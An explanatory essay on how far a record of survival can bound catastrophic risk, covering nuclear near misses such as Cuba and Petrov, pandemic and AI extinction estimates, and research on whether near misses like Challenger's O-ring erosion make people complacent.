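The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, and no country has attacked another with a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since. If the risk of an attack is p each year, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81.

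| Yearly risk of a nuclear attack | Chance of 81 years without one |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, but it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one. Setting a ceiling in the same way as for natural extinction gives about 2.8 per cent a year at a relative likelihood of one in ten, and about 16 per cent at one in a million. These ceilings are much higher than the natural ones because the record covers only 81 years.

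These figures apply to the average risk, so the risk in a few years could have been much higher. Suppose the chance of war was one in three in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and 0.5 per cent in every other year. The chance of getting through all 81 years without war would still be about 45 per cent.

The anthropic shadow hardly affects this record, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. In some climate models, a war between the United States and Russia kills more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, which would still leave about 3 billion. Even if half of all nuclear wars killed everyone, the effect would be modest. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, 44 per cent of worlds would have no nuclear war in 81 years, 28 per cent would have one with survivors, and 28 per cent would have nobody left. Of the worlds that still had people, 61 per cent would have had no nuclear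 war, instead of 44 per cent. If only one war in a thousand killed everyone, the figure would stay at 44 per cent.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, consider another simple estimate, a rate of 1 in 72 a year, based on one nuclear war (the Second World War) in 72 years of nuclear weapons. They reject this figure partly because only one country had the bomb in 1945, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. The risk also changes from year to year with international politics, and the count leaves out the times when a nuclear war nearly started.

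The usual explanation for the long gap is deterrence, in which neither side attacks because it expects to be destroyed in return. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that this makes the probability of nuclear war almost zero. Scott Sagan replied that war could still start through an accident, a false alarm or a crisis that escalated. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *99.9% Safe Maneuvers* adds that people under great stress often behave irrationally, and that neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to come so close to war in 1962. If deterrence usually works but can fail under stress, we would expect long quiet periods and a few very dangerous weeks.

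### Cuba in 1962 and Petrov in 1983

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. After thirteen days, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

During the crisis, American forces found a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped depth charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. In others, which Baum and colleagues trace to the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine was never close to firing. The American warning system also misidentified a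 satellite as a missile heading for Florida during the crisis.

*Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, a report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, says that documents and testimony from both sides show many points at which the crisis could have escalated. Some arose from incomplete information, some from subordinates who acted inappropriately, and some from plain mistakes.

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

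### What a near miss shows

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. One person may conclude from the Petrov incident that the safeguards worked, and another that the world was nearly destroyed. Historians disagree in the same way about the whole nuclear era. Baum and colleagues contrast a 2014 study in which Patricia Lewis and others argue that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war with a 2017 paper in which Bruno Tertrais argues that none since 1945 did.

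If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors and then the Soviet leaders would still have had to believe it and order a launch, with only minutes to decide. On the more alarming account of B-59, Arkhipov's refusal was the last obstacle to a nuclear explosion at sea, though the Americans could still have chosen how to respond.

How reassuring a near miss is also depends on whether the same safeguard would work again. A rule that two officers must agree before a launch protects every submarine that has it, so a near miss that ended well because of the rule is more reassuring than one that ended well because of a single officer's good judgement, which protects only the submarine he is on.

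The number of incidents also suggests that the typical one was probably not very dangerous. Baum and colleagues list 60, and if one of these is the Second World War, 59 ended without a nuclear attack. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all 59 would have been about 0.2 per cent. At 5 per cent each it would have been about 5 per cent, and at 1 per cent each about 55 per cent.

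A few of them could still have been. If three incidents each had a one in three chance of causing a war and the rest had none, the world would have escaped about 30 per cent of the time. The record therefore counts against the claim that the world has been on the brink dozens of times, but not against the claim that it has been there two or three times. To find out which incidents those were, historians have to study each one. (How near misses affect people's behaviour is a separate question.)

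### Hellman's four steps

Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, objected to treating the long peace as proof of safety. In 2008 he summed up the common view as "Nuclear deterrence has kept the peace, so let's not mess with success." He replied that nobody could call an alternative too risky without knowing how risky the present policy was, and he could find no study that had estimated that risk.

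Hellman proposed probabilistic risk analysis, which he says has improved safety in nuclear reactors and space systems. Engineers who use it break an accident down into smaller failures, some of which have happened often enough to be counted. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, describes four steps by which a crisis like the one over Cuba could go from an initial event to a full-scale war.

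| Step | Hellman's figure | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An event that could start a major crisis | 6% a year | Three events in about 50 years |
| The event leads to a crisis | 33% | One of those three events |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10–50% | Judgement |
| Its use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | Judgement |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 0.02 per cent a year, or 1 in 5,000. The high figures give about 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. The 81-year record does little to narrow this range, since it is only about 1.5 times as likely at the low rate as at the high rate.

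The three events were the 1962 crisis, a threat by President Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and NATO's plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Baum and colleagues point out that with slightly different luck there might have been none, or five or six, so they think Hellman should have used ranges for the first two steps as well. By standard statistics, three events in 50 years are compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 6 a year.

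Hellman calls his estimate a lower bound because it covers only one route to nuclear war. It is a lower bound only if his figures for that route are not too high, and two of them are judgements about events that have never happened. But his method makes clear which numbers are in dispute. According to Johns Hopkins APL, his proposal eventually led Congress to order a study of how to analyse the risk of nuclear war.

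### War by false alarm

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the risk of another route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to a disaster. This method multiplies the probabilities of two failures if both are necessary and adds their rates if either is enough.

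In the American warning system, operators hold a conference to investigate when one type of sensor detects a possible attack. They hold a second, more serious conference if another type of sensor also detects it. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they hold a third and brief the president, who decides whether to launch. The time available ranges from about half an hour for missiles launched from another continent to almost nothing for missiles from a submarine close to the coast.

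From 1977 to 1983 there were between 43 and 255 alarms of the first kind each year. Alarms of the second kind occurred in only three of those years, two in each. Past causes of false alarms include a faulty computer chip, wild animals and a training tape loaded at the wrong time.

Barrett and colleagues ran their model 10,000 times with different plausible values for the uncertain numbers. In one version, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and in the other only during a crisis.

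| When leaders might launch | Average yearly risk | Median | Middle 90% of results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In calm periods or crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
| Only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

The top of the range looks too high, because at 7 per cent a year the chance of avoiding such a war in the four decades before their study was only about 1 in 18. At the median of 0.9 per cent, it was about 70 per cent.

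The model also relies heavily on the uniform prior behind the rule of succession. Barrett and colleagues use this prior for steps with no recorded cases, such as a false alarm that reaches the president. Suppose there have been 30 serious false alarms in 35 years, and none got that far. Under the rule, the next one has a 1 in 32 chance of reaching the president, or about 2.7 per cent a year if alarms continue at the same rate. With only 15 alarms, the chance would be 1 in 17 for each alarm and about 2.5 per cent a year. Halving the number of alarms hardly changes the yearly risk, because it also halves the evidence that the system can stop them. Much of the estimated risk therefore comes from the shortness of the record rather than from what happened in it.

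Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their probabilities are probably too high and that the model leaves out many possible failures. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to particular values. The model may be most useful for comparing precautions, which a record of safe years cannot do. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year.

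Baum and colleagues extended the approach to 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start, but declined to put a number on the total, because they thought it would require too much guesswork. In their model, the yearly rate of nuclear war is

The combined rate of launches from real threats and false alarms is (rate of real threats × chance that one leads to a first strike) + (rate of false alarms that leaders believe × chance that one leads to a launch).

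International tension can raise all four quantities. If a crisis doubles each of them, the total rate quadruples, so a few tense weeks may carry as much risk as several quiet months.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares nuclear policy to Russian roulette. He thought the world pulled the trigger about once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and once a year during the war. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk is about 1.1 per cent a year before the invasion and 17 per cent a year during the war.

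The record since then is too short to refute him. At 17 per cent a year, there is a 58 per cent chance of three years without a nuclear war. If the risk stayed that high, the chance of ten years without one would be only 16 per cent, so his estimate would soon become hard to defend if no war occurred.

Arms control has also weakened. Ord had worried about the approaching end of the New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The only extension it allowed ran out in February 2026. However, no treaty limited the two countries' arsenals before 1972, so part of the safe record comes from years without limits. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has also fallen, from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023.

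### Comparing nuclear war with natural extinction

A nuclear war would not necessarily cause human extinction, so its yearly risk cannot be compared directly with the ceilings on natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a rough comparison using Kennedy's odds of between one in three and even. They suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity through nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks out sunlight and crops fail. At odds of one in three, the risk of extinction in 1962 would have been 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their loosest ceiling on the yearly natural risk (1 in 14,000) and more than 250 times their strictest (1 in 870,000).

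This compares the most dangerous year of the nuclear age with an average year of natural risk. If the risk of nuclear war in a typical year is 1 per cent, the same assumption, that such a war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, gives a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100,000. That is slightly below the middle ceiling on natural risk, 1 in 87,000, but almost nine times the strictest ceiling.

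The result also depends on the assumption that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. Climate scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere, and therefore about how severe the famine would be. A war that killed most people might still leave enough survivors in places such as New Zealand for the species to recover. If one war in 100,000 caused extinction, even Kennedy's odds of war would give an extinction risk of only about 1 in 300,000 for that year.

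Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this conclusion is far more speculative than their upper limit on natural risk. Their other example is a 1 per cent chance that humans warm the planet by 20°C. That figure comes from a 2009 paper, and later research has made such extreme warming look less likely.

### Natural diseases in a connected world

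Natural diseases are an old hazard, but modern travel may have made them more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take this point from David Manheim's *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk* (2018).

If our ancestors lived in a thousand groups that rarely met, a disease that killed everyone it infected might have wiped out one group and then disappeared for lack of new people to infect. This could have happened many times in 200,000 years without endangering the species or leaving any trace archaeologists would recognise. Our species' long survival shows that no such disease reached every group, but such diseases may still have been common.

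To allow for this, we could count only the years when conditions were more like today's. The table gives the yearly extinction risk with a relative likelihood of one in ten, calculated as before.

| Period counted | Approximate length | Ceiling on yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 |
| Since regular ocean travel between continents | 500 years | 1 in 217 |
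| Since mass air travel | 70 years | 1 in 30 |

The shorter periods give upper limits on the risk that are so high they are almost useless. The real risk is presumably far lower than 1 in 30 a year, but we need other evidence to show this. The diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas may have killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population, yet even these left survivors. Unlike their ancestors, people today also have vaccines and can isolate themselves when they hear of an outbreak.

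Expert estimates of the risk from natural pandemics are low. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, in which the median estimate was a 0.05 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would cause human extinction before 2100. Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at 0.01 per cent, including catastrophes that fall short of extinction. That is about as high as the strictest ceiling on natural risk allows over a century, so he evidently doesn't think travel has made natural diseases vastly more dangerous.

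Recreating the old isolation in an emergency would be hard. *The effect of the definition of 'pandemic' on quantitative assessments* models the spread of a disease between linked populations. Any reduction in travel lowers the risk of a pandemic when most travel passes through a central hub and there are few other links, but when there are many links and a lot of travel, people would have to stop nearly all of it to lower the risk much.

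### When there is no record at all

Humanity's survival for 200,000 years without engineered pathogens is not much evidence about the risk they pose. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, therefore build an estimate in steps, much as Hellman did. They start with a report's estimate of the annual chance that an accident in American research on especially dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic, which is between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. They double this to include deliberate misuse, which is about as serious a risk according to the report. They then multiply by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. The result is between 0.016 and 0.8 per cent a year.

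The highest figure is fifty times the lowest, and both are for a pandemic, not for extinction. The report they used put the deaths from an escaped natural influenza virus at between 4 million and 80 million, at most about 1 per cent of the world's population. The chance that an engineered pathogen would kill everyone needs a separate estimate. The median estimate in the 2008 survey was 2 per cent before 2100, forty times the figure for natural pandemics.

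For advanced artificial intelligence, the main substitutes for a record are surveys of researchers and arguments about how such systems might behave. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, begin with the natural record. They argue that nature has changed little in 10,000 years and has not wiped out humanity in that time, so humans would very probably be the cause of any extinction within a century. They note that, by the rule of succession, the natural risk for the next century is at most about 1 per cent. Using the full 200,000 years of human existence would have made their argument much stronger.

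This argument concerns the likely cause of extinction if it happens, not its probability. For the probability, Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level machine intelligence, such as extinction, was 5 per cent. Grace and colleagues later surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more.

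These surveys show that many people who know the technology take the risk seriously. But the researchers have never seen such an outcome either, so nobody can check their estimates against past results, as people can with weather forecasts.

### Is intelligence an advantage?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that the human record is long enough to support the reassuring view that intelligence has helped us survive so far and should help us deal with new dangers. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, compared with some 450 million for horseshoe crabs and around 3 billion for cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes.

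He adds that the species that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and able to eat many kinds of food, and he finds no sign that intelligence helped. Mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction today, partly because they have fewer young and take longer to raise them. He also argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that has led a species to threaten itself, for example with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. He thinks artificial general intelligence could have the same problem, even if it shared human values.

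A simple calculation supports his claim that 300,000 years is too short. At the higher of the mammal extinction rates given earlier, 1.8 per million years, a species has a 58 per cent chance of lasting that long. If intelligence halves the rate, the chance is 76 per cent, and if it doubles the rate, 34 per cent. Our survival therefore favours the view that intelligence helps, rather than harms, by only a little more than two to one.

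Klotz's comparison with older forms of life is weaker. He acknowledges survivorship bias, since the ancient lineages we can observe today are the ones that have not died out. He replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted for an extremely long time, while no intelligent one has yet done so. But he could choose his examples from the whole history of life, so he was bound to find some very old lineages, whereas there is only one species with human-level intelligence and it is young.

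He also compares one species with whole groups. Sharks have existed for more than 400 million years, but most shark species have not. The equivalent group for humans would be primates or mammals, which are also far older than 300,000 years. *Homo sapiens* is young even compared with the typical hominin species.

Species without intelligence may also endanger themselves. When cyanobacteria first filled the air with oxygen, they probably poisoned many microbes and may have helped to freeze much of the planet. Klotz accepts that the best objection to his argument is that an intelligent species might foresee a catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, and prevent it. He replies that no species has yet done this, and that humans have so far invented new dangers faster than they have learned to control them.

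## Whether surviving makes people careless

Surviving a danger could make people worse at guarding against it if they treat each lucky escape as proof that they were safe all along. A safe record can justify some confidence, so carelessness here means taking more risk than the record justifies.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Two solid-fuel rockets helped lift each shuttle off the ground. The rockets came in sections, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints, and on that cold morning hot gas burned through one joint.

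On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rings or blown past them, and the shuttles had still returned safely. Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the 1986 report of the presidential commission on the accident, describes how officials came to accept this damage. At each review they cited the earlier flights that had returned safely with the same problem, and the standard for approving a launch gradually became less strict.

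The worst erosion officials discussed before Challenger's last flight had gone a third of the way through the O-ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman thought this misused the term. If a new bridge carries its normal load and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. Nobody understood why erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so officials could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

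Feynman compared relying on earlier safe flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the second. The comparison is slightly unfair to NASA, which didn't know the odds as a roulette player does, so its safe flights were some evidence of safety, though very weak. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme's 24 flights before Challenger's last one were all safe. That had a 79 per cent chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were, so it favoured the managers' estimate by less than 1.3 to one.

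Other evidence strongly favoured the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that great care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. The damaged rings were also evidence against the managers, since a machine that fails once in 100,000 flights should rarely come close to failing in its first 24. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* quotes him as saying there had been "warning after warning after warning". The shuttle programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

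Feynman found that standards had slipped in the same way for the main engines, where turbine blades had cracked. The original rule was to certify a part for only half as long as two samples had run without failing. When blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. They also argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, not a cracked one, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

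The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the "normalization of deviance". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules. When they found something that departed from the design, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded the decision. That decision then became the starting point for the next review, so each step was small and nobody had to choose to be reckless. Feynman was harsher. He thought officials had fooled themselves, but he left open whether managers gave such low figures because they believed them or to impress people outside the agency. If they were trying to impress outsiders, their figures are weak evidence of how surviving affects judgement.

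Investigators studied Challenger so closely because it ended in disaster. Catherine Tinsley, a professor of management at Georgetown University, writes that many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow near misses. That could be true even if near misses made people more careful, because when an organisation fixes the problem after a near miss, there is no disaster to investigate. To find out how near misses affect people, researchers have to compare people who have had one with people who have not.

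### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a project. In some versions of the story the mission succeeded, in others it failed, and in the rest it escaped failure partly by chance. People rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, but their ratings of the manager whose mission failed were significantly different. An organisation that judges its staff this way will have little reason to investigate near misses.

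In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these people had learned something that justified the risk, as the survivors of Howard's game do when they conclude that they probably have safer jars. The researchers found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, much of the extra risk they took did not come from learning.

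In later experiments on hurricanes, about 100 people, including MBA students, imagined that they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance (ASIS, *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations*, 2011). One group heard nothing about earlier storms, another heard of a near miss the year before, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew of near misses were less likely to buy the insurance (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, 2011).

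Some reduction in worry would have been reasonable. Suppose a homeowner thinks it equally likely that a hurricane passing nearby has a 10 or a 30 per cent chance of damaging her house. Her average estimate is 20 per cent. After three storms that did no damage, it should fall to about 16 per cent, too small a drop to justify cancelling her insurance. If she knew from the start that the chance was 20 per cent, her estimate should not fall at all.

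The second hurricane experiment helps to separate these cases. Participants decided whether to evacuate, and the researchers varied the statistical probability of damage. Near misses still strongly affected the decision. Anyone who accepted the stated probability had little to learn from the earlier storms, so the effect looks more like carelessness than a sensible use of the record.

The first experiment was small, with three equal groups of about 33 people. In groups of that size, the share buying insurance could quite easily fall from 60 to 40 per cent by chance. The case therefore depends on the effect appearing in several experiments, and the same few researchers ran most of them.

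### "It held" and "it almost failed"

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that a near miss can make people bolder or more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The pattern held for households deciding whether to leave before a hurricane, for Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and for deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

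Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". Many events can be seen either way. If a line of trees stops a mudslide just above a house, the owner may decide that the trees protect it, or that the house would have gone if the trees had been a little thinner. Details of the harm that nearly happened make people more likely to see the event the second way. Dillon thinks people change their view of how dangerous an event is, not of how likely it is. If she is right, repeating the correct probability to people who have had a lucky escape may not make them more careful.

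If the same holds for nuclear weapons, someone who remembers Petrov's false alarm as the time the safeguards worked will probably see less need to improve them.

Leaders may be able to influence how their staff interpret a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports research by Peter Madsen, who found that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project. He adds that leaders have to back up what they say about safety, because employees quickly notice what their managers really value.

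### Real storms

Experiments may exaggerate how careless surviving makes people, because people imagining a hurricane have nothing to lose. In *Imagining Worse than Reality*, Reinhardt compared evacuees from real hurricanes with people who answered questions about hypothetical ones, and found stronger reactions to the hypothetical ones.

Studies of actual storms give the idea weaker support. Dillon describes research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina left their homes ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter did not find that this false alarm made residents reluctant to leave again when Hurricane Fran approached, and the earlier evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions.

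In 2019, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida while forecasters still thought Hurricane Dorian might strike there. The storm came close but never made landfall in the state, and several months later 255 of the same households answered the questions again (*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, 2024).

The average score for worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4. People's concern about the consequences of a flood and their estimates of its yearly probability and repair costs did not change significantly. The fall in worry is hard to interpret, because people worry less once a storm has gone. To show that the near miss caused complacency, the researchers would have needed to know how worried people were before Dorian appeared. The survey also measured only attitudes, so it cannot show whether anyone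 took fewer precautions.

A study from China supports the worry about complacency more strongly. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, surveyed 533 households in five cities where freezing rain sometimes brings down power lines and blocks roads. Using a statistical model of how the answers were related, they estimated that households that had been through repeated ice storms with little disruption had a 75 per cent probability of treating the hazard as routine, and only a 12 per cent probability of being well prepared with supplies and plans for a power cut. Households that had experienced more severe disruption tended to be better prepared.

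Cheng and colleagues recruited volunteers instead of drawing a random sample, and questioned each household only once, so they report associations, not causes. Some of these households may also be right to prepare less. If ice storms have repeatedly done little harm in a street, perhaps because its power cables are underground, its residents have less need of candles and tinned food. The researchers cannot tell these households apart from those that have been lucky.

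An experiment on flooded subways is the clearest record of people becoming bolder and then correcting themselves. In *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions* (2026), participants decided in each of ten rounds whether to let trains through. They grew more tolerant of risk after the fifth round, when 49 per cent of their decisions were optimal. Incidents of trapped trains rose to 46 in the seventh round, the most in any round. Participants then overreacted and stopped trains that would very probably have got through, so optimal decisions fell to 37 per cent in the eighth round before recovering to 45 per cent by the tenth.

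### Does belief in a protector lower precaution?

Someone who thinks God will prevent a disaster might see less reason to guard against it, though Riedener and others deny that Christianity justifies this. In 2015 a team of psychologists reported nine studies in which reminders of God made people more willing to take risks with no moral element. They suggested that people expected divine protection. Other researchers later repeated two of the studies with 1,104 participants and found no effect. The combined results of the original and repeated studies were about 11 times as probable if reminders of God made no difference as under a standard alternative hypothesis.

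This removes much of the experimental support for the idea that faith in protection makes people reckless. But the test covered only two of the original experiments, and a brief reminder is very different from a lifetime of faith, so religious belief may still affect precaution.

Using an American survey from 2007, the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found that belief in the Second Coming of Jesus lowered the probability of strongly supporting government action on global warming by almost 20 per cent. The effect was about 12 per cent after they adjusted for party, ideology and distrust of the media. They argue that people who expect the world to end have less reason to pay for benefits in the distant future. Expecting God to keep the world going is a different belief, although it could also lead someone to oppose climate policy.

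The Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults about religion and the environment in April 2022. Among those who thought humanity was living in the end times, 51 per cent called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62 per cent of those who did not. The gap looks less like an effect of the belief when we compare churches. Members of historically Black Protestant churches were more likely than evangelical Protestants to think that these were the end times (about 76 per cent against 63 per cent), yet they were also twice as likely to consider climate change that serious (68 per cent against 34 per cent). Black and white Protestants in the United States mostly vote for different parties, which probably explains much more of this difference in concern than their beliefs about the end times.

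Religion can also encourage precaution. In the same survey, about 80 per cent of Americans with a religious affiliation agreed that God gave humans a duty to protect and care for the Earth. But people can accept that duty and still oppose a particular climate policy, so their agreement shows little about what they would do.

Secular trust in a protector may have a similar effect to faith. In Florida, de Wolf and colleagues found that people who trusted local officials to limit flooding were less concerned about its consequences, but did not differ significantly in how much they worried or how likely they thought a flood was. If the officials had built good defences, that trust was reasonable. People who felt less in control of their lives, and might therefore attribute events to fate, did not differ significantly in how they saw the risk of a flood.

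### From shuttles and storms to extinction

Among the hazards that could end humanity, nuclear war is most like the shuttle. Warning systems produce frequent false alarms, trained staff handle them under written rules, and each alarm that ends harmlessly can make the next seem more routine. Vaughan's account could apply there with few changes. A century without an engineered plague leaves no comparable events to examine, so people are more likely never to think about the danger than to misread a near miss. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, notes that people often neglect such events beforehand and overestimate the risk of similar ones after a catastrophe.

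Surveys about climate policy are a poor guide to how belief in providence affects precautions in general, including those against extinction. Climate change divides Americans by party, and climate policies raise the price of fuel, so a believer who opposes them may have no objection to a telescope that looks for asteroids.

The evidence that people recover from overconfidence applies least to extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Participants in the subway study became more cautious after trains got trapped, and NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two years after Challenger.

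### When people think the end is likely

Taking a danger seriously does not always lead people to guard against it either. Some people are fatalistic, believing that nothing they do will change the outcome. *The lived experiences and perceptions of middle-aged adults in Dominica* reports interviews with survivors of severe storms on a Caribbean island. All of them stocked up on food that would keep. One woman was also building a house on safer ground and another participant had fitted shutters, but others were resigned or planned to avoid the problem. They had all lived through severe storms, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain the resignation.

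In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) raise a similar worry using economics, without assuming that anyone is a fatalist. They think people usually dismiss the risk of extinction because it has never happened. They argue that taking the risk seriously would make people more impatient, and so less willing to pay for long-term projects, including those that prevent extinction.

Their model divides time into equal periods. In each one, humanity dies out with probability M. If it does not, each person dies with probability m. Both chances stay the same for ever, and people have no other reason to prefer the present to the future. A selfish person counts a benefit t periods away only if she will be alive to enjoy it, so she multiplies its value by

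(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t.

Someone who cares equally about every present and future member of her family multiplies the benefit's value by (1 − M)^t alone. If births replace deaths and the family stays the same size, somebody will be there to enjoy the benefit after she dies, unless humanity has died out. She still has to count the risk of extinction because nothing she does within her family can make up for it.

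The table shows how much each of them would value a benefit 50 years away, compared with the same benefit today, if the personal risk of death is 2 per cent a year. The figures are illustrative.

| Who is deciding | Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | Extinction risk of 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A selfish person | 35% | 22% |
| Someone who cares equally about her family's future members | 95% | 61% |

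A higher extinction risk reduces both valuations by the same proportion. A higher personal risk of death would make only the selfish person more impatient, provided the family stayed the same size. Growiec and Prettner conclude that caring about descendants prevents the impatience caused by people's own mortality, but not the impatience caused by extinction risk.

The model doesn't include money spent on reducing M, so the claim that impatience leads to less prevention rests on a verbal argument. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, that people may support a measure if they believe it will lower the risk. But almost anyone who pays for prevention believes that, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter.

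The starting point is also a problem. The paper says that governments now act as though M were roughly zero. A person who thinks the risk is zero has no reason to spend anything on preventing extinction, so admitting there is a risk cannot weaken that incentive. Admitting it could still weaken support for projects that people value for other reasons, such as a railway that will take 50 years to pay for itself.

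Beyond that point, the result depends on what the measure does. If every year has equal value and the yearly risk is M, humanity can expect 1/M years, counting the present one. That is 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1 per cent and 100 years at 1 per cent. We can then calculate how many expected years a measure adds at each level of risk.

| Effect of the measure | Gain if this year's risk is 0.1% | Gain if this year's risk is 1% |
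| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts the risk by a tenth for ever | 111 years | 11 years |
| Cuts this year's risk by a tenth, and the same danger continues afterwards | 0.1 years | 0.1 years |
| Cuts this year's risk by a tenth, and the risk is 0.1% from next year | 0.1 years | 1 year |

The first row fits the paradox, because prevention is worth less in the more dangerous world. The second row matches Thorstad's result for a constant risk, where the level of danger makes no difference. The third row shows the reverse of the paradox, since someone who learns the present is unusually dangerous has ten times as much to gain from acting now. Growiec and Prettner assume a constant risk, which rules out the third case. People who believe in a time of perils should therefore not expect the paradox to apply to them.

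The effect on impatience may also be too small to notice. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of about 33 per cent a year in experiments with adults, and about 5 per cent in models of whole economies. Raising the extinction risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent would add less than one percentage point to either. They present no data on whether people who come to fear extinction save less or become less willing to pay to prevent it.
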